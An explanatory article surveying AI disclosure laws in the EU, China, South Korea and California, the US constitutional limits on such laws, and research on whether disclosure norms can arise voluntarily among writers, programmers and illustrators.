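# Mandatory or voluntary AI disclosure: what the evidence says about laws and community norms

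## What does it mean to disclose AI involvement, and who can require it?

AI disclosure means telling an audience that an artificial intelligence (AI) system played a part in making a work or conducting a conversation. That part can range from correcting the grammar of a letter to writing the whole letter. A disclosure can be a sentence at the foot of an article, a spoken notice at the start of a phone call, a tag on a change to a computer program, or a signal inside an image file that only software can read. Some people disclose because a law, a publisher or a software project requires it, and many do not disclose at all.

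Disclosure matters more as AI output becomes harder to recognise. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, note that readers often cannot distinguish AI text from human writing and that detection software remains unreliable, so readers depend on what writers tell them. They use "disclosure" to mean only the act of revealing that someone or something else contributed. They treat attribution as a common way of disclosing, and giving credit as one motive for it. The information AI developers publish about their models, such as risk assessments or summaries of training data, is a separate question because it concerns a system in general rather than a particular work or conversation.

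### Three objects of disclosure

Disclosing AI involvement can mean telling people that they are talking to a machine, that a piece of media is synthetic, or that a person used AI to help with their work.

Someone who writes to a customer-service program may want to know that no human is answering. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which explain the disclosure duties in the European Union's AI Act, knowing this lets people decide how far to rely on the answers and how much to trust the exchange. The Act requires disclosure by the first interaction, because a notice at the end of the conversation would come after the person had already confided in the program or taken its advice.

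The danger of a synthetic image, recording or video is that people will believe something false about the world, for instance that a bridge has collapsed. The notice can be a label that people see or hear, or a provenance mark, which is machine-readable information (such as a watermark or signed metadata) that records how a file was made. Neither has to identify anyone. In its guidelines, the Commission tells companies to keep information about the creator out of the marking process, because the duty concerns the origin of the content rather than the person behind it.

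When a person uses AI to help with an essay or a program, the audience already knows whose name is on it, but wants to know how much of it that person did and whether they take responsibility for it. A plain yes or no tells them little. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which covers disclosure statements in research, lists what a fuller statement would contain: the tool and, where relevant, its version, the parts of the work it touched, the nature and extent of its help, and an affirmation that the authors remain fully responsible. Some people who would have to disclose also prefer to give more detail. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about things they had recently done with AI. Respondents who were cautious about disclosure generally wanted to describe how they had used the tool, often because they feared that a bare label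 would deny them credit for their own contribution. The survey is good evidence that some people have this worry, but it had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy users of AI, so it can't reliably show how common the worry is.

The draft of the EU's AI Act that El Ali, Venkatraj and colleagues (2024) examined in *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* had separate paragraphs on systems that interact with people and on deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that would pass for authentic. Sixteen researchers, designers and engineers worked through the draft in two workshops and raised 149 questions, including what counts as manipulation and whether it comes in degrees.

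### Four cases

Suppose a chatbot on a shop's help desk answers a customer under a human name, with no sign that it is a program, and a campaign consultant makes a realistic fake video of a politician admitting to taking a bribe. Or suppose a volunteer sends an open-source software project a patch (a proposed change to its source code) that an AI assistant mostly drafted, and an office worker asks an AI tool to polish an email to a colleague.

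The chatbot and the video give people false beliefs that they may act on. Reviewers of the patch, by contrast, can read the code and see what it does, though they may still want to check AI-written code differently and to know that a human takes responsibility for it. The colleague who received the email may lose nothing by not knowing that AI was involved, but may care a great deal if the message was an apology.

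The AI Act roughly follows this division. Its duties cover the chatbot and the video, but the Commission's guidelines exempt source code, grammar correction and light stylistic polishing from the duty to mark AI output. That leaves the patch and the email largely to other authorities. However, if a tool rewrites the email so that its style, structure and meaning change, the guidelines require the tool's maker, not the office worker, to mark the result. The disclosure threshold is the degree or kind of AI involvement at which a duty begins, and anyone who writes a rule about AI help has to set one.

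### Who can require disclosure

Disclosure practices come from, in order from most to least formal, law, institutional rules, community rules, unwritten norms and tool defaults.

A disclosure law is a statute or regulation that the state enforces. Unlike a publisher's or software project's rules, it can bind people who never agreed to it. The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026.

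An institutional rule comes from a platform, publisher or conference and covers everyone who uses it. El Ali and colleagues quote one from the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computing research, which allows authors to use generative AI to create content but requires them to disclose it fully. An author who dislikes the rule can publish elsewhere.

Community rules are also written down, but a self-governing group sets them for its own members. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have a rule that patches made with AI help should carry an "Assisted-by" tag. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in. At that meeting, kernel developer Sasha Levin promised to put something in writing but did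 not commit to enforcing it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* also bars AI agents from signing off on patches and makes the human who submits a patch fully responsible for it.

Where there are no written rules, disclosure depends on norms. No rulebook tells office workers whether to mention that AI polished an email, and one respondent in the survey by Wei and colleagues said, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails". People sometimes try to start a norm by arguing for it. In *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, Tietze (2025) urged programmers who let Claude Code, an AI programming agent, record changes they did not come up with to credit the agent as the author of those changes.

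A tool's default is the least formal source of disclosure, because a user complies with it by doing nothing. A default attribution is a notice that a tool adds automatically unless the user removes it. For example, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to every change it records. *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits* (Velazquez, 2026) explains how to remove the line with a short entry in a settings file.

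The sources do not always agree. Claude Code's default line begins "Co-Authored-By", but the kernel's tag begins "Assisted-by", so a programmer who keeps the default discloses AI help without following the kernel's rule.

### What makes a practice a norm

A norm depends on what people believe about each other. People can also share a behaviour without caring whether anyone else does it, which makes it a collective habit. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Most people do it, but each would do it whatever the neighbours did.

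Bicchieri's definition takes a behavioural rule *R*, a type of situation *S* and a population *P*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a sufficiently large part of *P* consists of people who know that *R* exists and applies to *S*, and who prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs:

- an empirical expectation, which is the belief that enough other people in *P* follow *R* in situations of type *S*;
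- a normative expectation, which is the belief that enough other people think one ought to follow it.

For some people these are enough. Others also need to believe that those who expect compliance may reward it or punish a breach. These punishments are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism, whereas a legal rule carries formal sanctions.

A person who loses either belief also loses the preference. A programmer who is willing to credit an AI assistant if everyone else does may stop after noticing that nobody does. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) includes the prevalence of disclosure among the social influences on writers, who may think disclosure is unnecessary when they rarely see it.

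Norms of this kind apply where interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the other nothing. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does, because defecting pays 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

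Disclosure can set a contributor's interests against the project's. When two contributors both disclose AI help, reviewers know how the work was made and the project benefits. But if only one discloses, the other may look more skilled. There is also some evidence of a conflict between writers and readers. In a study of 727 people who judged hypothetical cases, Fang and colleagues found that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary.

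A norm changes how the players rank the outcomes. In Bicchieri's account, a norm follower likes mutual cooperation best, followed by mutual defection, defecting against someone who cooperates, and finally cooperating alone. Such a player does best by matching the other's move, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.

Under this definition, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone follows it. Many members of a forum might be ready to disclose AI help, but each may be waiting to see others do so. Norms about private conduct, which includes most AI help with writing, are also weak because people can endorse them in public and ignore them unobserved. Bicchieri conjectures that this may help such norms outlast others, but that they may then decay quickly once people learn how common violations are.

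A written rule doesn't create the expectations by itself either. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner (Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*) proposed that contributors stop naming specific AI models in the "Assisted-by" tag because, he said, this gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies". The colleague who circulated the proposal wrote that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them. Contributors who see their tags removed have less reason to believe that anyone expects them.

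### Three routes to a norm

*Shaping New Norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2023), which takes a complex-systems approach, distinguishes three ways a norm can arise: a formal authority imposes it, an informal authority promotes it, or it emerges spontaneously. The paper counts laws as norms.

Governments can enforce rules on AI, but they must write them before they know what the technology will do. Baronchelli cites Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 as a cautionary example. It limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in cities, required a flagman to walk 60 yards ahead, and stayed in force for 31 years. Laws also have limited power over people who set out to misuse AI, and legislators need expertise from companies that have a stake in the rules.

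Journals and universities are informal authorities. They can influence people widely but can enforce rules only within their own remit, and a student or author can go elsewhere. They had to respond as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and Baronchelli thought they would tend to write rules for the technology of the moment and copy whichever institution had acted first or had the most prestige. Journals that ask authors to disclose AI use can also hardly check whether they comply.

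Spontaneous norms emerge as people try to coordinate with those around them, without anyone intending the overall result. In models and laboratory experiments, several conventions compete, sometimes for a long time, until one rapidly takes over. A committed minority can later overturn it. In one experiment this took 25% of the population, and modelling has suggested that a smaller share could be enough. The winning convention need not be the best one. Baronchelli gives the example of journals all coming to expect authors to declare that ChatGPT edited their text. This disclosure norm would burden researchers who are not native English speakers, although no existing rule requires authors to declare a human proofreader.

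Laws belong to the formal route, and institutional and community rules mostly to the informal one. Tool defaults don't fit well into either. A company that builds default attribution into its product has no authority over programmers, but it can fill the public record with disclosures that nobody chose to make. Other programmers may take these as evidence of what their peers do, so a default could create an empirical expectation before any normative one exists.

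Some people want a general legal duty to disclose AI use, because those who cannot recognise AI output need to know about it whether or not the maker's community expects disclosure. Others want regulators to support norms that develop from the bottom up instead of imposing universal mandates. Kraishan (2025) argues for this second approach in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, based on a study of programmers.

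## What do disclosure laws require?

Disclosure laws in the European Union, China, South Korea and California all cover particular kinds of AI product or output, but they bind different groups. The EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers, who make AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. China's rules also bind ordinary users and the platforms where they post. South Korea and California mostly regulate the companies that supply AI.

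### The EU's four duties

Article 50 of the AI Act has separate rules for conversations with AI, for AI output in general, for systems that analyse people's emotions or bodies, and for deepfakes and some published text.

Article 50(1) requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Article 50*, which reproduces the legal text as amended to 27 July 2026, includes an exception where this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. According to the Commission's guidelines, a line in the terms of use is not enough because people rarely read it. The rule does not cover an employee who drafts replies with an AI tool and sends them personally, since the customer is still dealing with a human. AI agents, which can make bookings or negotiate contracts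 by themselves, must reveal that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A provider that cannot predict whether an agent will contact people must build that agent to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Under the guidelines, these are two separate requirements, so a watermark that only the company can check would not comply. The rule also covers works that mix human and AI material, but it exempts tools that only make minor edits. Marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. By late August 2026, Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by its Claude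 models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition systems, or of biometric systems that sort people into categories, to tell the people exposed that the system is operating. Deployers need not explain its purpose, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty applies whether the analysis happens live or later. Another part of the Act generally prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, even with a notice.

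Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes. The Commission's test has three parts: the content must closely resemble its subject, the subject must be one that exists or could plausibly have existed, and the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful. The last part depends partly on what the audience expects, so ordinary special effects in a film are unlikely to qualify. People must be able to see or hear the label without special software, so a deployer cannot rely only on the provider's hidden mark. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work.

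The same paragraph covers AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council decision. An AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label, nor does private correspondence, even if it is written for work.

### Who escapes the EU duties, and who enforces them

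The Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. This exempts students who use AI to write their homework and private individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from deepfake videos counts as a professional and has to label them. The provider's duty applies in either case. If a family puts a deepfake on its Christmas card, the family need not tell anyone, but the company behind the image generator must still mark the file.

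Platforms that only host other people's content aren't deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels, and a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, addresses the prominent marking of deceptive media on very large platforms. Providers and deployers outside the EU can have duties under Article 50 when people use their systems' output in the EU. Open-source AI systems aren't exempt from the article.

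All four duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU's amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent also began on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That ban carries higher fines, and labelling the images does not make them lawful.

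Deployers do not have to go back and label deepfakes made before August 2026. For public-interest text, however, the requirement depends on the publication date. An article that an AI system wrote in July 2026 but a website published in September needs a label unless it qualifies for the human-review exception.

A company that breaches Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone may complain to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the rules for the EU's own institutions.

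The Commission's AI Office has a narrower remit, covering systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the amended Act, it can inspect premises, demand explanations of how a system works, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling get a more predictable way to show that they comply.

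### China's chain of labels

China's labelling measures assign duties at each stage between the AI tool and the audience. Four agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025 (Mok, 2025, *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*). They cover text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and "other information" made with AI, as translated in Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can perceive, from implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data.

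In China, providers must add explicit labels to AI content that could mislead or confuse the public. A chatbot, for example, needs a visible text notice in an appropriate place, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. Users who post AI content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, as Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains. Platforms must verify the labels. Douyin, a short-video app, tells creators to declare their use of AI and tries to detect and label any undeclared material itself, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

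A private person who posts a deepfake must therefore disclose it under Chinese law but not under the EU's AI Act. However, China lets a provider leave off the explicit label if a user asks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. The provider must first set out the user's labelling responsibilities in an agreement, and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The labelling duty then passes to the user, and the logs leave a record for investigators.

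Internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities punish breaches of the measures under existing laws. The measures themselves contain no fines. They are based partly on the Cybersecurity Law, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*.

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, partly because of the labelling rules. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. Those totals don't measure how strictly China enforces labelling, because the campaign targeted false information, impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors. A set of cases that the Cyberspace Administration published on 15 September is better evidence. HexCode's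 *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) includes a case on labelling AI content among the four it says companies should study.

China has also added rules for particular industries. Since 1 September 2026, makers of AI-generated micro-dramas, which are very short serials, have had to display a prominent notice in every episode, according to HKCNA's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). The same report describes a new national standard for customer service under which a business can't refuse to honour a promise merely because its chatbot made it, so telling customers that they are talking to AI doesn't release the business from what the chatbot promises.

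### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users in advance when a product or service relies on generative AI, or on "high-impact" AI of the kind used in health care or lending. They must also indicate that a generative system's output is artificial, and clearly label synthetic sound, images and video that are hard to tell from reality. As in the EU, artistic works may carry the notice in a way that does not interfere with enjoying them. The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer services built on it, so someone who only uses an image generator does not have to disclose anything. Fines can reach 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars, but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose them.

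California has several narrow statutes instead of one general act. The oldest, SB 1001, has applied since July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with people in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The statute sets no penalty, so enforcement relies on the state's general law against unfair competition.

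SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, programs designed to meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It does not cover customer service bots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly say that it is not human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI even when no reasonable person would mistake it for a human. By default, it must also repeat the reminder to minors at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

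SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in AI images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. The act does not cover text. A second statute, AB 853, moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duties began. From January 2027, it also requires large online platforms to show users any provenance information attached to a file, and from 2028 it requires makers of cameras and other recording devices to offer provenance marks.

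| Law and start date | Who owes the duty | Trigger | Form | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1): 2 August 2026 | Provider | Direct interaction with people, unless obviously AI | Clear notice by the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, Article 50(2): 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Provider | AI-made or AI-altered audio, images, video or text | Machine-readable mark and a means of detection | Same |
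| EU, Article 50(3): 2 August 2026 | Deployer | Emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Notice to the people exposed | Same |
| EU, Article 50(4): 2 August 2026 | Deployer | Deepfakes; public-interest text without human review and editorial responsibility | Label that people can see or hear | Same |
| China, labelling measures: 1 September 2025 | Providers, platforms and users | AI-made content; explicit label if it could mislead the public | Explicit label, metadata and user's declaration | Set by existing laws |
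| South Korea, AI Basic Act: 22 January 2026 | Companies that develop or offer AI | Generative or high-impact AI; realistic synthetic media | Advance notice and label | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| California, SB 1001: 1 July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot | Intent to deceive in order to sell or to influence a vote | Clear statement that it is a bot | Up to $2,500 per violation under unfair competition law |
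| California, SB 243: 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Risk of mistaking the bot for a human; any known minor | Notice, with repeated reminders for minors | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation |
| California, SB 942: 2 August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users | AI images, video and audio | Hidden mark, optional visible label, detection tool | $5,000 per violation per day |

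### Limits on disclosure laws in the United States

American disclosure laws also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had raised reached charities. The Court reasoned that forcing people to say something they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech, so the state needs a strong justification and a narrowly drawn rule.

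Advertising and other commercial speech get less protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no fee" services to say that clients who lost might still owe costs. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The Court was stricter about required disclosures in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against notices that California required pregnancy centres to provide. One notice concerned state-provided services, including abortion, that the centres did not offer.

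A company's notice that its chatbot is not human looks much like the lawyers' notice in *Zauderer*, since it is a short factual statement about the company's own product. A law that made every novelist, blogger and campaigner disclose AI help would be much harder to defend, because most of what they write is not commercial. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets and treated an author's name as content that the author may include or omit. Someone who prefers not to mention an AI assistant could make a similar argument.

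California's laws on election deepfakes ran into these limits. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election content and allowed parody only with a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, sued. In October 2024 federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, noting that a label of the required size would fill the entire screen in Kohls's video. He struck the law down in August 2025. That month he also ruled against AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

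The rulings do not show that every label on a deepfake is unconstitutional. AB 2839 was mainly a prohibition, and the label it required was so large that it would have hidden the joke. Another California law, AB 2355, requires political committees to state when AI generated or substantially altered an advertisement. This rule is more modest because it applies to organisations that already have to put disclaimers on their advertisements.

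Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that force developers or deployers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment.

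An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Overriding one requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. The federal legislation proposed in the order would not override state child-safety laws, which could protect at least the parts of SB 243 that concern minors. The order's planned federal disclosure standard concerned AI models, not particular works or conversations.

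### Which of the four cases does each law reach?

A universal disclosure rule would require disclosure of AI involvement in all settings and communities. None of these laws comes close to that, as the examples of the chatbot, the fake video, the patch and the email show.

The EU, China and South Korea all clearly require a notice when a shop's chatbot answers under a human name. In California, SB 243 excludes customer service bots, and SB 1001 applies only if the shop intends to deceive customers in order to make a sale. A bot that poses as "Emma" while truthfully explaining the returns policy may therefore break neither law.

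The EU's AI Act requires the consultant to put a visible or audible label on the fake video of a politician taking a bribe, because the consultant is working professionally. If a private supporter made the same video and posted it without payment, the Act would require only the hidden mark from the tool's provider, though the video could mislead just as many voters. Chinese law would require the unpaid supporter to declare the video as well. South Korea places the disclosure duty on the company that offers the tool. In California, SB 942 requires a hidden mark if the tool is large enough, and AB 2355 adds a notice if a political committee runs the video as an advertisement.

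EU, South Korean and Californian laws do not require a volunteer who submits an AI-drafted patch to tell the project's reviewers that AI drafted it. China's rules might cover code posted on a public site under the phrase "other information", but they require explicit labels for content that could mislead the public, and few patches could. Under EU law, coding agents count as interactive systems, so an agent that discusses its own patch with reviewers must be designed to tell them that it is an AI, although the code itself needs no mark.

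None of these laws requires an office worker to tell a colleague that AI polished an email. The AI Act's labeling duty for text covers only what is published, China's rules for users cover what they post online, and the South Korean and Californian laws apply to the companies that supply the tools.

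## Why might disclosure have to be compulsory?

The laws in force mostly cover cases like the shop's chatbot and the fake video, but not the patch or the polished email. People who want a wider duty to disclose usually argue that silence about AI use wrongs the audience. Others argue on economic grounds that too few people will disclose unless they have to, even if nearly all of them would prefer that everyone did. An older result in economics counts against compulsion, because it implies that audiences can infer what silence means.

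### The moral case

In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a general law years before ChatGPT. It would require designers to make autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and every such system to identify itself at the start of an interaction. This would apply even between machines, so a bot sent to buy a car could distinguish a human dealer from another bot.

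The name "red flag law" comes from the Locomotive Act of 1865, which Baronchelli treats as a warning against premature rules. Walsh concedes that the act restricted vehicles more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it, but thinks the public had a right to be warned until society had adjusted. He also accepts that legislators might repeal a red flag law for AI once AI was common.

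The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a more alarmed case in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. He argued that they would do enormous damage to human trust even if people learned to expose them. He also feared for democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed, because whoever controlled the counterfeits could manipulate voters through their fears. He proposed a watermark like the pattern that protects most banknotes, with phones and computers built to detect it and warn their users.

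The historian Yuval Noah Harari also made the comparison with fake money, and called for 20-year prison sentences for technology executives who let bots pass as people, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'*. Three years after Dennett's essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus renewed the call for a US federal law. His *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* describes a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a scam that used a deepfake of Mark Carney. Marcus would go beyond disclosure and stop chatbots from using the first person.

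These advocates rely on three premises: that undisclosed AI deceives people, that the deception deprives them of an informed choice, and that someone must be answerable for what a machine says or makes.

A writer who keeps quiet about using AI misleads the audience only if they assume that a human did the work. There is some evidence that audiences do assume this. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who saw unlabelled pictures tended to credit the ones they liked to humans, whatever the real source. The pictures had no obvious AI defects, so the viewers had little else to go on. But such assumptions can change. One respondent to a survey by Fang and colleagues thought disclosure unnecessary because "almost everyone has transitioned to using AI". If all readers came to believe that, silence would no longer deceive them about whether AI was involved, though it might still mislead them about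 how much.

Informed choice matters only if the information could affect someone's decision. Walsh's example of online poker is an easy case. A bot never tires and computes odds accurately, so players have good reason to want to know they are facing one. Other cases are harder. A critic quoted in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), a study of reviews on the Steam games store, said that AI labels "make no sense" because AI will soon play a part in nearly all games, and compared them to labels naming a game's programming language. Another of Fang and colleagues' respondents saw no need to disclose because readers might be biased against AI work.

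That last reply is weaker than it seems, because people often choose for reasons that others find irrational. Some prefer a hand-knitted jumper to an identical one from a factory, and a shop that hid the difference would still take a choice away from them. The audience's preferences therefore count for something, but they have to be weighed against the burden on the person who must disclose, and mild curiosity about whether AI polished an email counts for little.

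The premise about answerability supports a duty to take responsibility, rather than the duty to disclose that it usually accompanies. Dennett wanted makers to be liable for any misuse of their products, which would give victims someone to sue whether or not the product carried a label. The Linux kernel's rule that a human takes full responsibility for every patch would also work without an "Assisted-by" tag. The EU's AI Act lets human review and editorial responsibility replace a label on public-interest text. Disclosure helps most where nobody would otherwise know whom to hold responsible, as with an AI agent negotiating for an unnamed company.

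Some readers of Daily Nous objected to Dennett's word "counterfeit". In his own philosophy, a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps predict what it does, so they asked what made a useful chatbot a fake. Another reader replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. Whatever chatbots really are, the argument for disclosure requires only that people care whether they are dealing with a human and often cannot tell.

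### Objections to a blanket rule

In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, legal scholars at the University of Washington, accept that bots can do harm but oppose a single disclosure law for all of them. They argue that the government can justify requiring disclosure in a particular context, such as to protect consumers from deceptive sales calls, but that no one justification covers every context.

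A blanket rule would therefore cover too much speech. Some artists run social media accounts that appeal to people because they can't tell whether a human or a program is writing, and disclosure would ruin that work. The rule would also fail to prevent much of the harm. Political bots do damage in bulk, by inflating a politician's following or flooding a hashtag with nonsense, and they could still do both if they were labeled. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that labels won't teach people to question what they read or help platforms find malicious bots faster.

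Lamo and Calo's most original objection is that enforcing a disclosure law could unmask people who post anonymously. Suppose an anonymous account keeps criticising a local politician, who reports it as an unlabelled bot. A prosecutor can investigate only by finding out who is behind the account. If a person wrote the posts, they have lost their anonymity without breaking any law. A platform or trusted third party could certify that an account belongs to a human without naming anyone, but a prosecutor would not have to accept the certificate.

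A universal disclosure rule would make this problem worse. Proof that an author is human does not show that the author worked without AI, so an accused writer might have to hand over drafts, notes and chat histories as well.

Lamo and Calo conclude that legislators should proceed piecemeal and name the harm each rule addresses. In an article for BuzzFeed News, they suggest that governments might do better to hold platforms accountable for neglecting the problem. Their objections apply much more strongly to a rule for all writing and art than to a notice on a shop's chatbot. Most existing laws are of the narrow kind they recommend.

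### Could audiences work it out for themselves?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how sellers might reveal the quality of their goods without a law requiring it. This result, which economists call unravelling, requires that sellers know the quality of their goods, that they can prove it at no cost, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller says nothing.

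Suppose five illustrators each sell one picture, and buyers care about how much of the work a human did. Buyers who knew the truth would pay 100 for the picture drawn entirely by hand, 20 for the one made entirely by AI, and 80, 60 and 40 for those in between. If all five illustrators stay silent, buyers cannot tell the pictures apart and pay the average, 60, for each. The illustrator whose picture is worth 100 can therefore gain 40 by proving that no AI was involved. The other four pictures are worth only 50 on average, so buyers lower their offer for each to 50, and the next illustrator has a reason to disclose too.

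| Value of the pictures whose makers are still silent | Price of a silent maker's picture | Gain to the best of them from disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

Voluntary disclosure would begin with illustrators who used no AI saying so. Those who used a little would then admit it, so that buyers did not suspect them of using more. Eventually only those who left everything to AI would stay silent, and buyers would know what their silence meant, so a disclosure law would add nothing.

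### Where unravelling fails

Illustrators can rarely prove that they used no AI. If nobody can check the claim, all five will make it, and buyers will ignore it and keep paying 60. The problem is at least as bad for writing. Zhu and Molnar (2025) point out in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* that people can often expose plagiarism and ghostwriting but lack reliable tools to tell whether AI helped with a message, especially when it mixes human and AI text.

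There is experimental evidence that people distrust such claims. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had one group of people count emojis in picture grids for a bonus of £1, and let some of them use an AI system's answers. They then gave 491 people in Britain 40 pence each to keep or spend on destroying other people's bonuses, with each penny spent destroying five. These people gained nothing by destroying bonuses, yet on average they destroyed 36% of the bonus of those who had relied on AI for every task.

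In one experiment, participants deciding how harshly to punish others knew how often some of them had actually used AI, but had only self-reports from the rest. They punished people who reported no use more harshly than people who had verifiably not used it. An honest person who says "I used no AI" may therefore not get full credit for it. The experiment used a trivial task and anonymous strangers, so it doesn't show how strong this suspicion would be among colleagues who know each other.

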